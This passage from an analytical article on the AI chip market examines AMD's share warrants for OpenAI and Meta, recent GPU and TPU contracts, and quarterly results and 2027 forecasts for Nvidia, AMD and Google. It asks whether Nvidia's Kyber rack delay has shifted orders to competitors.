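To encourage OpenAI and Meta to buy its GPUs, AMD took the unusual step of giving each company a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, but it has to earn them in stages. The first batch vests once AMD has delivered one gigawatt of GPUs, and OpenAI gets the full number only if it buys six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, ending at $600, and OpenAI has to meet certain technical and commercial conditions. OpenAI loses the right to buy any shares it has not earned by October 5, 2030.

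Meta's warrant has the same number of shares, price and final target, according to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). It expires in February 2031.

RTÉ reported that when AMD signed the OpenAI deal, it had 1.62 billion shares and was worth about $267 billion, or $165 per share. The 160 million shares in each warrant therefore equalled about 10% of the existing shares. They were worth about $26 billion at $165 per share and would be worth $96 billion at $600.

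Six gigawatts of Helios racks would cost roughly $150 billion, based on Mujtaba's price estimate and 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt. At a share price of $600, a customer that earned every share in its warrant would recover more than half of that. This is rough because later generations will have different prices and may use more power per GPU, but the warrant is clearly a very large discount if AMD does well. The discount comes from AMD's other shareholders, who each end up owning a smaller part of the company.

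The $600 target looked remote in 2025 but no longer does. The website Boardroom Alpha has since listed AMD's market value at about $850 billion, or roughly $510 per share.

The warrants already affect AMD's accounts. Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*, notes that the value of AMD's customer warrant liabilities changed by $1.1 billion during the quarter. The change apparently reduced AMD's profit, because net income rose only 6% from the previous quarter while operating income rose 42%.

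According to both filings, OpenAI and Meta each made a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt. Two of the twelve gigawatts in the headline figures are therefore firm orders, and the other ten are optional. A customer with a warrant has good reason to order the optional gigawatts even if Kyber arrives on time.

### Contracts since July 6

| Date | Customer | Supplier | Size | Delivery |
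|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 20, 2026 | Microsoft | AMD | Not disclosed | From the second half of 2026 |
| July 22, 2026 | Anthropic | AMD | Up to 2 GW | First gigawatt from the first half of 2027 |
| October 27, 2026 | Oracle | Google | Not disclosed | From 2027, over several years |
| Early December 2026 | Meta | Crux AI, with Google's TPUs | 375 MW, not yet signed | Part of the capacity planned for 2027 |

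AMD says Microsoft will use Helios to run frontier models for itself and its customers. This is high-end business that AMD did not have before, but neither company gave a volume or a price, according to HotHardware's *AMD Scores Major Azure AI Win With New Microsoft Infrastructure Deal*. The deal could cover a few hundred racks or many thousands.

AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of their deal, whereas OpenAI can acquire a stake in AMD, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* observes. The full $5 billion is about a tenth of what two gigawatts of Helios racks would cost on the same rough estimate. Anthropic could spend the money on AMD's racks, so part of AMD's revenue from the deal may be AMD's own money.

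Kyber's delay probably didn't cause either July deal. AMD announced both about two weeks after SemiAnalysis's posts, and companies rarely agree on a gigawatt of computing that quickly. Anthropic was also already using AMD's MI355X. Large buyers may have heard about the midplane problem from Nvidia or its suppliers before the public did, so the delay could still have influenced the last stage of negotiations. But deliveries to Microsoft begin in 2026 and those to Anthropic in the first half of 2027. Nvidia had never planned to sell Kyber that early, so the alternative for these deliveries was a Vera Rubin NVL72.

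Anthropic's second gigawatt and Oracle's TPUs are better candidates, because both would overlap with the gap that Kyber's delay is supposed to leave. Anthropic's second gigawatt may arrive in late 2027 or 2028.

The buyers don't cite Kyber as a reason either. In AMD's announcement, Tom Brown of Anthropic says that the company is "securing the capacity we need" and that diverse hardware lets it match each job to a suitable machine. The announcement mentions neither Kyber nor Nvidia. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke of "performance, scale and choice", according to HotHardware. Mark Zuckerberg gave a similar reason in February, more than four months before the report of Kyber's delay, when he called AMD's deal an important step "as we diversify our compute".

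Such statements are weak evidence about motives. Anthropic and Microsoft depend on Nvidia for much of their computing, so they would gain little by publicly blaming it when they order from AMD. They might also use Kyber's delay privately to seek better terms from Nvidia, as OpenAI reportedly used the threat of switching to TPUs.

Nvidia has also won large orders since July. In August, Amazon agreed to deploy two million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. They would need nearly six gigawatts at the Ohio density, almost three times the maximum size of Anthropic's contract with AMD. Amazon made the commitment after the report of Kyber's delay, and it covers the first year in which Nvidia had planned to sell Kyber. Amazon was evidently still willing to buy from Nvidia, though the announcement doesn't show which racks it expects to receive.

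### The latest quarterly results

| | Revenue | A year earlier | Growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, data centre | $107.6 billion | $51.2 billion | 110% | $56.4 billion |
| AMD, data centre | $8.5 billion | $4.3 billion | 97% | $4.2 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | $15.2 billion | 103% | $15.5 billion |

Nvidia's and AMD's data centre revenues grew by nearly the same percentage, but Nvidia added more than 13 times as much revenue. AMD's data centre revenue was about 8% of Nvidia's, down from 8.5% a year earlier, so it grew slightly more slowly than Nvidia's over the year as a whole.

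AMD's data centre revenue grew faster than Nvidia's in the latest quarter. By Blackwood's figures, AMD's rose by 27% from the second quarter. Nvidia's rose by 21%, from the $89.0 billion that Nvidia (2026) had reported for the quarter to July. AMD first shipped its Helios racks in volume in the third quarter, so they probably contributed to its growth, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

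Nvidia's quarter ended on October 25, about four weeks after the other two. Because Nvidia is growing so quickly, the later dates noticeably lower AMD's share. If Nvidia's sales rose steadily between the two quarters, AMD's share for matching months would be about 8.4%.

The categories differ even more. Nvidia's data centre business made up about 93% of its $115.8 billion total revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That business consists mostly of AI systems and the networks between them. AMD's category combines AI GPUs with server CPUs, which many customers buy for ordinary computing or to use with another company's AI chips. OpenAI, for example, chose AMD's CPUs for the first systems built around its own accelerator, according to Kovar.

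AMD didn't publish separate figures for AI and server CPU revenue, but it expected AI revenue to overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter. AI revenue must therefore have been the smaller of the two in the third quarter, at less than $4.3 billion. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's data centre revenue.

AMD's AI sales also seem to have grown more slowly than its CPU sales. Lisa Su said that server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled, according to Kovar. Since the whole segment grew by 97%, the rest of it, which is mostly AI GPUs, must have grown by less than that. Su attributed much of the cloud demand for CPUs to AI agents, which need them to run programs and use tools. AMD would benefit from that demand even if Kyber were on schedule.

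Google Cloud's total is even less useful for measuring Google's TPU business, because it includes office software, storage, Gemini subscriptions and rented Nvidia GPUs. Haranas reports that Thomas Kurian called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to growth but gave no amount. Kurian also said that Google Cloud Platform, the main cloud service, brought in the vast majority of revenue, and that growth was very strong even without TPU systems. Hourly TPU rentals are presumably part of the platform's revenue, so they would not be counted as sales of TPU systems.

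Google may still be close to AMD in size as an AI chip supplier. If TPU systems accounted for a fifth of Google Cloud's revenue increase (a hypothetical share), they brought in about $3 billion more than a year earlier, not counting any rentals.

Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers are a more useful comparison, because these customers are the most able to turn to AMD or Google. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, reports sales of $60.1 billion to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to other data centre customers. Sales to the other customers had grown by 195% in a year, which implies that sales to hyperscalers grew by only about 71%. This could mean that hyperscalers were moving some of their spending to other chips, or that laboratories were renting more from specialists such as CoreWeave, which Nvidia counts among the other customers.

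Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers sped up after the Kyber report, rising 23% from the previous quarter, compared with 19% for its other data centre customers. Buyers had ordered most of those systems before July, so the increase doesn't rule out lost orders for 2028. It does show that Nvidia's largest customers were still accepting racks they had already ordered.

### Forecasts for 2027

AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, with data centre AI revenue more than doubling and server CPU revenue roughly doubling, according to EconoTimes' *AMD expects revenue growth above 80% in 2027 on AI chip demand* (2026). Su said this overall growth rate is more than twice what AMD had expected at the end of 2025, according to 郑's *AMD强劲财报刺激盘后股价大涨，预计明年营收增超80%* (2026).

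AMD's revenue was about $10 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.5 billion in the second and $13.4 billion in the third, and the company forecasts $17 billion for the fourth. That would make about $52 billion for the year, and 80% growth would bring 2027 revenue to about $94 billion. 郑 reports that data centres should account for more than 80% of that revenue, or at least $75 billion.

Nvidia's forecast of 75% growth implies roughly $740 billion in revenue for fiscal 2028, which covers nearly the same months. If data centres keep their 93% share, they would bring in about $690 billion. AMD's data centre revenue would then rise from 8% of Nvidia's to about 11%. This would be a real gain for AMD, but Nvidia would add about $320 billion in total revenue, compared with a little over $40 billion for AMD.

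Contracts from before July can explain much of AMD's expected gain. An analyst on AMD's November call put the deployments planned for 2027 at roughly three gigawatts, and Su replied that AMD knew which data centres the GPUs would go to, according to Kovar. The first gigawatts for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic total three gigawatts. Some of OpenAI's and Meta's will arrive in 2026, which leaves room in the 2027 figure for Microsoft, Oracle and smaller customers such as Vultr and HUMAIN, which AMD named at the Helios launch.

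Three gigawatts is about what Nvidia sells in a single quarter. Colette Kress gave a range of $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. At those figures, Nvidia's data centre sales in its latest quarter equal 2.7 to 4.3 gigawatts.

Nvidia's forecasts show no sign of a Kyber problem. Seven weeks after the report of a delay, Nvidia gave its first year-ahead forecast, predicting 70% growth, which implied about $100 billion more revenue than analysts had expected (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). It raised the figure to about 75% in November. On December 1, Kress repeated it and said that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia has backed the forecast by adding $111 billion to its supply commitments in one quarter, according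 to secwatch.observer.

Nvidia's forecast implies that its revenue per week will grow by only about 4% in the current quarter. The company expects revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, which is 12% more than in the previous quarter, but secwatch.observer notes that the current quarter has an extra week. AMD expects its own revenue to rise by 27%. Nvidia also assumes no sales of data centre computing products to China, so its weekly growth could slow or recover for reasons unrelated to AMD, Google or Kyber.

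### Why sales can't yet reveal the effect of the delay

The latest results only run through October 2026, long before Kyber was due. A customer that dropped Kyber in July would so far have changed only its plans and perhaps its orders, and suppliers don't record revenue until they deliver.

The shortage of AI hardware is a bigger difficulty, because it could hide the delay's effect even after 2027. Suppose Nvidia can build 100 racks and has orders for 130, while AMD can build 10 and has orders for 15. If the Kyber delay leads customers to move 10 orders from Nvidia to AMD, Nvidia still sells 100 racks and AMD still sells 10. The change in demand shows up only in waiting times and perhaps in prices. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026), Kress expects supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028. If Kress is right,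 Nvidia could lose some Kyber customers and still meet its forecast by selling the same parts to other customers in Oberon racks.

Nvidia could also lose enough business to double AMD's AI sales without a visible drop in its own results. The 3% margin of error in Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter is $3.9 billion, and AMD's AI sales in the third quarter were at most slightly more than that. AMD's accounts would show the gain, but they would not separate customers who wanted a bigger scale-up domain from those who wanted more memory, a lower price, free shares or any GPU they could get.

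Later purchases by existing customers may be better evidence than new contracts. OpenAI and Meta can still buy ten gigawatts under agreements they signed before the report. If they order MI500 systems for late 2027 or 2028 sooner than they had planned, the delay may have helped AMD. The warrants also make these orders hard to interpret, since each extra gigawatt brings the customer closer to more shares. Orders from buyers without warrants, such as Microsoft and Anthropic, would be stronger evidence, especially if they specified a domain of more than 72 GPUs.
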